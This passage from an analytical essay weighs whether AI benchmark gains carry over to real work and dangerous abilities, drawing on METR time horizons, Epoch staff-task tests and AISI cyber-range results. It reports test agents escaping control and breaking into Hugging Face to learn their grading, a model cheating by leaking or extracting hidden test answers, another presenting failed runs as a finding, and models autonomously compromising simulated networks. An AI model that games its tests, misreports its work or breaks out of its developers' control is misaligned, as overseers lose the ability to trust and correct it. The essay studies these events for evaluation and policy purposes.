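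The best reply is that a badly named test can still be informative. Scores rise together on tests with different flaws, which a flaw in one test alone cannot explain. Nor can a Clever Hans effect explain success on problems whose answers nobody knew, and Mitchell's own essay credits AI systems with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. Poor tests can also make a system look weaker than it is. Mitchell notes that models do much better on the grid puzzles when the colours are written as numbers than when the puzzles are shown as pictures, so a regulator who had only the picture scores would underestimate the models.

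How a system gets its answers matters most when the method would stop working outside the test. An image classifier that relies on rulers in photos is dangerous in a clinic whose photos don't include them. But if a program finds a security flaw by an unusual method, the flaw is still real. The argument about names is therefore a good reason to distrust broad claims based on one score, but it gives little reason to assume that the system is weak.

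People who disagree sharply about the future of AI can agree on the limits of narrow gains. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI rapidly becoming superintelligent. They expected existing benchmarks to reach their ceiling by about 2028, but agreed that high scores would not amount to automating real work. They also agreed that AI would remain unsuitable until at least 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability.

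### Mythos and the trend line

Marcus's argument is about where recent gains come from:

- The most striking gains are in software and mathematics, where a program can often check the answer.
- They owe much to training aimed at those fields and to conventional software attached to the model.
- These methods may not work nearly as well where no program can check the answer.
- Therefore the gains are weak evidence of progress towards general capability.

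Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after the evaluation group METR published a new version of its time-horizon graph. The graph showed Mythos completing tasks that take a skilled person about 16 hours, and some people on social media reacted with alarm. Marcus pointed out that the tasks were all in software development and that the success rate was only 50%. He wrote that a model that can do 16 hours of programming might be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

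A simple calculation shows how much the success rate matters. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If its 50% time horizon is 16 hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is

P(t) = 0.5^(t/16)

The model would then reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about five hours, 95% on tasks of up to about 70 minutes and 99% on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Real models may not follow this formula, but it shows how someone can be impressed by the 16-hour figure and still not trust the model to work unsupervised for an afternoon.

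In the same formula, though, whenever the 50% horizon doubles, so do the horizons at every other success rate. After about six doublings, the model could do tasks of nearly 15 hours with 99% success. Marcus himself says that METR's 80% graph has the same general shape as the 50% one, only much lower. Low reliability is a good reason not to hand over important work today, but it would be a lasting obstacle only if reliability stopped improving. Marcus thinks the doubling will eventually end, just as a baby that doubles its weight in four months does not keep doing so until college, but regulators cannot infer from this when it will end.

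For a broader measure, Marcus relied on the technology writer Ramez Naam, who had plotted Mythos on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found it close to the existing trend. If so, the model was exceptional at coding but not an exceptional step in general capability. The computer scientist Cal Newport read the cybersecurity results similarly. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he described a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on one benchmark as "solid incremental progress". But the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, which makes the improvement seem larger.

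Naam's finding that Mythos was on trend is less certain than it looks on a graph, because Epoch had not scored the model. Anthropic had placed Mythos on its own version of the index, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and Naam converted Anthropic's numbers to Epoch's scale. According to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, few scores connect the two versions, so their values are not directly comparable. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, on Anthropic's scale, Mythos represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter on Todd's essay noted that both findings start from the same Anthropic data, so whether Mythos was on trend or advancing nearly three times as fast depends on how one converts the scores and draws the trend line.

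Even if Naam was right, a regulator would have little reason to relax, because the trend is steep. Epoch AI has found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. A year of progress at the faster rate equals about 28 months at the slower one. A model that is exactly on trend may still be the first to do something dangerous.

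Naam's finding also gives some reason to doubt that the gains are narrow. If a model stays on the trend of an index built from dozens of benchmarks, its average ability across them has risen at the usual rapid pace. The index gives a lot of weight to mathematics and coding, so this does not refute Marcus. But a model that is unusually good at coding and otherwise on trend has improved at a wide range of tasks, and at coding most of all.

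Marcus attributes much of the progress to tools such as programs that run code or check a proof. He sees this as support for his long-held view that neural networks need to work together with explicit rules and symbols. He may be right, and this matters for predicting whether larger models alone will keep improving. But companies sell the model and its tools together, and criminals can use them together. Schneier (2026), a security expert, writes that much of what has changed in recent AI agents is the harness, the ordinary code around the model. An assistant that misunderstood a request used to be merely annoying, but a harness lets an agent act on its misunderstanding. An agent asked to get coffee might order a cup for delivery in three weeks or buy a coffee plantation.

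A regulator who tests a model without its tools may underestimate what people will soon be able to do with it. A better harness can also raise a system's abilities after the model goes on sale. Marcus's argument still supports only a prediction about where progress will slow down. If the gains depend on automatic checking, they should be smaller in work where nobody can write a program to check the results.

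Marcus guessed that Mythos would complete fewer than 20%, and perhaps fewer than 10%, of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on online freelance work. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, completed 15.8%, which fits his guess. But the best system had completed only 2.5% when the benchmark came out less than eight months earlier. The newer models also ran with better supporting software, which may account for part of the rise.

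### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every one of these gains and still deny that they justify drastic measures. Their argument, from April 2025, is about what happens after a model improves:

- Better AI methods affect society only when people turn them into products and other people change how they work in order to use them.
- Both steps take time, especially where mistakes are costly.
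- Benchmarks measure progress in methods.
- Therefore a jump in a benchmark score says little about how large the effects will be or when they will arrive, and institutions will usually have time to respond.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, uses the bar exam as an example. GPT-4's high score showed progress in methods. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes two further steps that the exam did not test. Somebody has to use the model to build a better legal research tool, and then law firms have to adopt the tool on a large scale.

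Electricity is their main historical comparison. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification still hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The benefits came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Something similar seemed to be happening with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) noted that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users turned to its reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after these became available. Figures like these date quickly, but they show that use can lag far behind access.

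In that guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic people are to their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. On this view, news about benchmarks should barely affect how worried people are.

That argument is persuasive for economic transformation. To change an economy, AI has to change the habits of millions of people and the rules of many organisations, and a higher score alone does not change either. Even the critical reply *AI is not normal technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

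The argument is much weaker for harms that do not need wide adoption. A small group of criminals can start using a new model on the day they get access to it, without rebuilding a factory or persuading a profession. Many of the obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also depend on people wanting to avoid mistakes. Hospitals test new tools because patients could die and courts could hold the hospital liable. In her debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says that developers have to wait while a system fails in real conditions and learns from it, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. But an attacker can practise on a private copy of the target's software and does not need the victim's consent.

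Narayanan and Kapoor also discussed misuse in 2025, but on different grounds. They argued that a request for a persuasive email doesn't show a model whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the main defences must be elsewhere, in spam filters, secure browsers and staff training. In cybersecurity, they expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can find and repair flaws in their own systems before anyone attacks. They called the risk of bioweapons real, but thought that controls on dangerous materials would work whether or not the attacker had used AI. They left military AI out of their analysis.

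Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their position on misuse depended on defenders staying ahead. They opposed limiting the spread of cyber abilities "unless this offense-defense balance changes". If it did change, slow adoption by ordinary businesses would not help and could make matters worse, since a company that is slow to adopt AI will also be slow to use it for defence.

### The 2026 revision

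Narayanan and Kapoor changed part of their view in September 2026, after AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents. In the best-known incident, OpenAI was testing hundreds of agents that it had not sold to anyone. The agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. A year earlier, the guide had stated that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it.

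In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they "underplayed the importance of jaggedness", which led them to underestimate how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

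Mitchell observes that a model's skill at one task often does not predict its skill at similar tasks. Sceptics usually cite this unevenness, because people find it hard to believe that a model which cannot book a trip could be dangerous. But it is also a reason for concern, since a system can be unreliable at office work and still become very good at breaking into computers. The more uneven AI is, the less a regulator can learn about its most dangerous ability from its ordinary failures.

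Kapoor and Narayanan now think it plausible that better agents will shift the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers, and they consider the evidence strong enough to call for urgent action. This considerably changes the debate about narrow gains, because two of the best-known sceptics now accept that progress in one field can justify acting before anyone has shown general capability or widespread harm. They still reject the assumption that an agent outside its developer's control will inevitably cause a catastrophe, and they want governments to deal with specific risks one at a time.

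They also stand by what they call the continuity hypothesis, that AI's dangerous behaviour will become visible while the damage is still small, so society will have a chance to react. They count the recent incidents as support because the agents were far from causing serious harm, they were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public response was fierce.

The incidents fit the hypothesis, but they are a weak test of it because people can count only the incidents they discover, and any that agents concealed well would be missing. An early warning also helps only if it leaves enough time before serious harm and companies use that time. In cybersecurity, where Kapoor and Narayanan themselves misjudged the speed of progress, a major incident could follow soon after a minor one.

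### What would change their minds

Raji and colleagues set the hardest standard. They argue that no finite set of data can represent a general ability, so no benchmark score, however high, would be enough, and the evidence would have to come from how systems perform in particular real settings. Mitchell's standard is easier to meet. She wants researchers to repeat questions to see whether the answers stay the same, vary details that should not matter, try other tests of the same ability, and look for shortcuts that could explain the result. Most of her objections would no longer apply to a model that passed all of these checks and whose scores predicted its performance at work.

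Marcus's claims are easier to check against numbers. Success rates of 95% or 99% on long tasks, rather than 50%, would count against him. So would comparable gains in work that no program can check, or a model well above the trend on a broad index that Epoch had scored itself. His 20% limit on the Remote Labor Index applied only to Mythos, so a later model could exceed it without proving him wrong, but that result would still weaken his broader expectation that AI will be able to take over few whole jobs.

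Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the evidence has to come mostly from outside benchmarks. In 2025 they named the speed of adoption as a key measure, and said they had seen no rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If AI clearly outperformed people at either, that would count against their view that human performance in these areas is already near its limit.

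They also allow capability some role. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, is meant to become a warning system for when agents are good enough to transform a particular field. They say that reaching such a threshold would cast much more doubt on their claims about slow adoption, and they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The test of the continuity hypothesis is harsher, because the clearest evidence against it would be a serious disaster with no smaller incident before it.

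## Do gains on easily checked tasks carry over to judgment and real work?

Marcus expects progress to be slower where no program can check the results. In November 2026, Epoch AI, OpenAI and METR published new evidence on this within four days, all from work that is hard to grade automatically. In each case, models did worse than people might expect from their benchmark scores. There is much less agreement about whether the gap is closing.

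It helps to separate how well models do a kind of work today (level), how fast they are improving at it (rate), and how much training on one kind of task improves performance on another (transfer). A model might be poor at judging research ideas but improving quickly, and all of that improvement might come from training on research ideas rather than from its coding practice.

### Why quick checks matter

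In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. For a programming task, the grader can be a set of automatic tests that runs in seconds. The method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction. The choice may take a year to pay off, and even then colleagues may disagree about whether it was good judgment or luck.

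The grader's accuracy matters as well as its speed. Suppose one attempt in ten is good. If automatic tests pass 95% of good attempts and 1% of bad ones, 91% of the attempts they reward are good. If a hurried reviewer passes 70% of good attempts and 30% of bad ones, only 21% of the rewarded attempts are good. That is still about twice the share that random picking would give, so the model can learn from such a reviewer, but it needs many more attempts, and each one takes longer to grade.

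That is true only if the reviewer's mistakes are random. If the reviewer always prefers confident prose, extra training will make the model sound more confident whether or not it is right.

Models can also score well on automatic tests by cheating. In a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

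Much professional work is more like the reviewer's case than the automatic tests. If practice on checkable tasks also improves judgment, the coding gains of 2026 are an early sign of much broader ability. If not, AI could become superhuman at programming and mathematics while companies and laboratories still need people to decide what is worth doing.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Much of the debate is about METR's time horizons, such as the 16-hour figure for Mythos. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice.

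METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the task's length. In symbols,

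P(t) = σ(β (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function as in Epoch's index. The slope β (beta) sets how quickly the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. The horizon h is the task length at which the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If β were 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours.

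A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model can work unattended. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

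METR's original tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one against clear criteria. People and models both start with little background, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also found that success rates dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

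Even for software, the length of task that AI models can complete is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The rate at which time horizons grow is more certain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

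An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but leaves the growth between models unchanged. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the real growth in horizons would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

### METR's November update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR needed the new tasks because its older set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

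The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. METR earlier estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but 89 days for models released since 2024. The new estimate is between the two and much closer to 89 days, so growth on checkable software tasks has not slowed much, if at all.

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful, or if they refer to different sets of designs.

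Performance on these tasks is therefore low. The change since last year is evidence of improvement, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In an earlier test in June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Such choices require judgment that a program can't assess just by checking whether an experiment reached its target.

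The November update shows how well models perform on checkable software tasks and how fast they are improving. For judgment, it shows how well they perform but gives only a rough idea of how fast they are improving. It does not show whether gains on checkable tasks carried over to judgment, because outsiders do not know how much the developers trained their models on tasks like designing evaluations.

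### What happens when researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports on real tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents. On tasks of two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46% of the time, up from 23% in March.

These success rates cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. If they keep the hardest tasks for themselves, 46% overstates how well the agents would do on all research work. Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide some of the agents' improvement. In an invented example, 90% of the tasks delegated in March are routine and 10% are hard. The agents complete 25% of the routine tasks and 5% of the hard ones, or 23% overall. By November, researchers trust the agents more and delegate equal numbers of routine and hard tasks. The agents now complete 65% of the routine tasks and 27% of the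 hard ones, or 46% overall. With March's mix of tasks, the overall rate would have been 61%.

There is some reason to think something like this happened. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. It also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement describes what the system can do, while the 46% measures how often agents succeed at much shorter tasks. Both can be accurate, but a manager would care more about the success rate.

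The success rate also varies with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. A program can test much of what matters in inference code, such as whether it gives the right output and how fast it runs, so these results do not fit a simple division between checkable and uncheckable work. Agents can fail at easily checked tasks because the work is difficult, the code is unfamiliar or they lack background information.

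Researchers use these agents heavily despite the failures, and Udinmwen puts the highest spending at $23,000 a day. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if a person can spot the failures quickly. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and a failed attempt is worthless. If checking takes 20 minutes, the researcher spends 20 minutes on every task and another three hours on each of the 54% that fail, an average of just under two hours per task. If checking takes two hours, the average is more than three and a half hours, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

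Easy checking therefore both speeds up training and makes a half-reliable agent worth using. An agent with the same success rate at planning legal strategy or choosing research topics would save far less time, because the person checking its answer might have to redo most of the thinking.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Its reviewers graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

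A score of 82% means that the output met 82% of the marking criteria, not that the model finished 82% of the tasks. If a task had ten criteria and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. With a 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, in an October round with slightly older models, the models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgment. When asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too cluttered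 to read easily.

The absence of any passes understates what the models can do. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models could fail nearly every task in each future round even as they take over more of Epoch's work.

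Epoch's test is better evidence of how well models perform than of how quickly they improve. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. If the tasks and marking stayed the same, Anthropic's newer model had gained 17 points within weeks and OpenAI's had gained none, but two rounds are too few to establish a rate of improvement. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias could affect training too, because developers who have no automatic test may use a model as the grader, and a biased grader would reward the weaker work.

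### Is the gap really 33-fold?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time on benchmarks and in real work. The lengths he derives from benchmarks are 33 times the length for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the length for Google's. He concludes that forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

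The benchmark horizons in Naam's ratios are estimates converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements. For the leading models on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours at 80% success, which he reports as 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

METR's November result was up to 27 hours at 50% success, a much easier standard than 80%. With a slope of 0.6, a model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 132 hours, nearly five times what METR measured. With the same slope, METR's 27 hours becomes 5.4 hours at 80% success, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times. This comparison is rough because METR's new tasks differ from the old ones, but part of the 133-fold gap seems to come from the conversion. That supports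 Naam's complaint about extrapolation but is little evidence against METR's measurements.

The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare results for the same models, but the two sets of results still do not measure the same quantity. METR's hours are the time a capable newcomer would need. If OpenAI's hours are the time needed by researchers who know the code, a task that takes them 12 minutes might take a newcomer an hour. METR also tries to remove or repair confusing and broken tasks, whereas nobody does this for the requests researchers make during a working day.

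Impossible tasks, which Naam lists among his critics' objections, can greatly shorten a horizon at 80% success. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request contains a mistake or the data does not exist. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length, even though the agent is just as good at the possible tasks. The 50% horizon shrinks by only about a third. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

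The gap looks smaller at 50% success. A curve of METR's kind that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours crosses 50% at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The two figures come from different models and slightly different dates, so 12 is no more exact than 33, but the drop from 33 to 12 shows how much the ratio depends on the success rate chosen. A ratio of 33 also doesn't mean that models are 33 times less capable at real work, because hours of human work, like points on Epoch's index, are not equal units of capability.

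Even so, the gap remains. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI itself found its models weaker on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam has shown that models are considerably less dependable at real research tasks than the benchmark trend suggests, though the exact ratio deserves little weight.

Naam also finds that, at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a faster pace. Assuming slopes between 0.4 and 0.6, it corresponds to the 50% horizon doubling roughly every three to five months, which is not far from METR's rate. Both findings could be right if agents are getting better at longer tasks but still fail a fairly constant share of short ones, for reasons such as missing information. Four months of data from one company are not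 enough to establish the rate.

### Behind, or improving slowly?

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that many sceptics confuse being worse at a task with improving at it slowly. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check.

Naam's ratio and Todd's estimate may describe the same gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grow as fast as those on METR's tasks, doubling every 3.6 months, they are about 18 months behind. Disagreement about the growth rate matters far more for what happens in 2028 than for what models can do now. If horizons on real work double only half as fast, the gap widens to more than 300-fold within two years. Starting from 12 minutes, OpenAI's agents would by then manage two-hour tasks with 80% reliability, compared with 20-hour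 tasks at the faster rate.

Todd's evidence on conceptual reasoning comes from LMCA, a collection of more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models each score the arguments, and researchers compare their scores. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend continues they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. METR (2026) used the same collection when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so the November result on philosophical arguments probably comes from it too. If so, both sides are drawing on the same set of arguments. Models performed worse than people in METR's result, but Todd's graph shows them improving fast.

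For research taste, Todd cites a benchmark on which models design experiments, for example to find the best way to train a model for a particular job. Better designs reach the same performance with less computing power. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026, and Todd connects this with the acceleration of research described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

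The evidence on legal work comes from a test of realistic tasks by Harvey, a legal AI company. GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in March, but by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%. The two results appear to come from different versions of the test, so the change in the test may explain some of the rise. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, which is evidence of growing adoption but not of the work's quality.

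These examples show that AI is improving at more than mathematics and coding. They are weaker evidence that judgment is improving as fast as coding, and Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be progressing more slowly than average. Measuring progress on any kind of work requires a way to score it, which tends to favor the parts that are easier to check. LMCA tests whether a model can rate an argument, but not whether it can think of a new one. The research benchmark measures how efficiently a model reaches a given goal, so it doesn't test the choice of goal, which is where Mythos 5 went wrong in METR's test.

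Todd also explains the progress by arguing that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. This is persuasive when graders make random mistakes, as the hurried reviewer did, but less so when they share a consistent bias, such as the preference for their own work that Hong found in models.

### Transfer is the hardest to measure

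Todd also argues that AI generalises from easily checked tasks to harder-to-check ones. His graphs cannot establish this, just as benchmark scores cannot show whether we are in Epoch's "deep" world or its "contingent" one. GPT-6.2 may do better at legal work because its coding practice carried over or because OpenAI paid lawyers to write training tasks. OpenAI's figures on delegated work have the same limitation, since the company can train its agents on the kinds of task its researchers delegate.

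A developer could measure transfer by giving one of two copies of a model extra practice on checkable tasks, then comparing both copies on judgment tasks that neither had practised. Human graders would need to score the answers without knowing which copy wrote each one. Outside researchers can rarely run this experiment on leading models because they cannot repeat the training.

Without such an experiment, Epoch's staff-task test is suggestive evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, but Fable 5.2 scores 17 points higher on Epoch's own work. Whatever raised GPT-6.2 Astra to the top of the benchmarks improved its planning, analysis and design less than Anthropic's methods improved Fable 5.2's.

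## Can a gain in one field be dangerous without general capability?

GPT-6.2 Astra met only 65% of Epoch's criteria for everyday staff work. That same month, in all 12 of its runs, it broke into the hardest simulated company network yet built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Which result a company would care about more depends on whether it is thinking of using the model as an analyst or is worried about intruders.

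The case for worrying about narrow gains is that each route to harm requires particular abilities, and a system can have those without being good at anything else. For example, a system could break into a network without being able to design a good chart. Whether a system has reached human level overall is therefore a poor test of whether it is dangerous. It is better to ask which abilities a particular harm requires, and whether anyone now has all of them.

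Go programs show how uneven a winning system's abilities can be. In 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat one of the strongest programs by exploiting a weakness that few human players, even weak ones, would have had. The program could still beat any professional who did not know about that weakness.

The argument can be put more exactly. Suppose a route to harm requires n abilities, and t_i is the level of ability i that it requires. People, ordinary software and AI can each supply an ability, so let a_i be the best level that an attacker can get from any of them. The route is open if

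a_i ≥ t_i for every i from 1 to n

This condition does not require general capability. The AI does not need to have every ability itself, since a criminal can supply the ones it lacks. But even a huge gain in one ability does not meet the condition while another is still below its threshold.

### When one skill is enough

Ability is usually a matter of degree, so probabilities describe it better than a yes or no. In a hypothetical four-step attack, the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of three steps and a 5% chance of completing the fourth, which gives an overall chance of about 3.6%. If AI raises the chance of completing the fourth step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 66%. If AI instead makes one of the easy steps certain, the overall chance rises only to about 4%. If two steps had started at 5%, raising one of them to 90% would still leave the overall chance at about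 3.6%.

A narrow gain is most dangerous when the skill that improved was the bottleneck to causing harm. The danger also depends on how many people can use the system. A skill that only a few vetted organisations can use adds much less danger than the same skill in a model that anyone can download.

The gain is also more dangerous if attackers need little help from other people and don't have to wait for whole industries to change how they work. Finally, the gain is dangerous only if defence is slower than attack. If defenders can use the same skill to remove a weakness before anyone exploits it, the gain may make people safer.

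### Cyber security

AISI's simulated networks test whether a model can carry out a whole attack rather than a single step. An early one, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended. AISI estimated that its 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once it had access to them, but did not know whether it could attack well-defended ones.

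AISI then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised it in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

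*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were 15.4 hours and $168, and one of its runs took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate on this network is at least 78%, but doesn't imply any particular success rate on a different network.

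*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI tested the models without the safeguards that public users would face. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security team monitored the network or responded to the intrusion. A set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and AISI thought that larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

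Most of these conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. But real networks contain old systems and forgotten accounts that Zero Energy did not have, so some companies may be easier targets than the simulation.

Active defenders could make an attack much less likely to succeed. If they had a 10% chance each hour of detecting and removing the intruder, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would survive only about 20% of the time. An attacker who tried ten similar companies would still expect to get into about two of them, at a cost of only $1,680 ($168 per attempt). The defenders' chance of success matters more when the target is a single well-guarded organization, such as a power company, but the December result includes no estimate of that chance.

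Results from tests on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' cyber abilities, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, "Elite".

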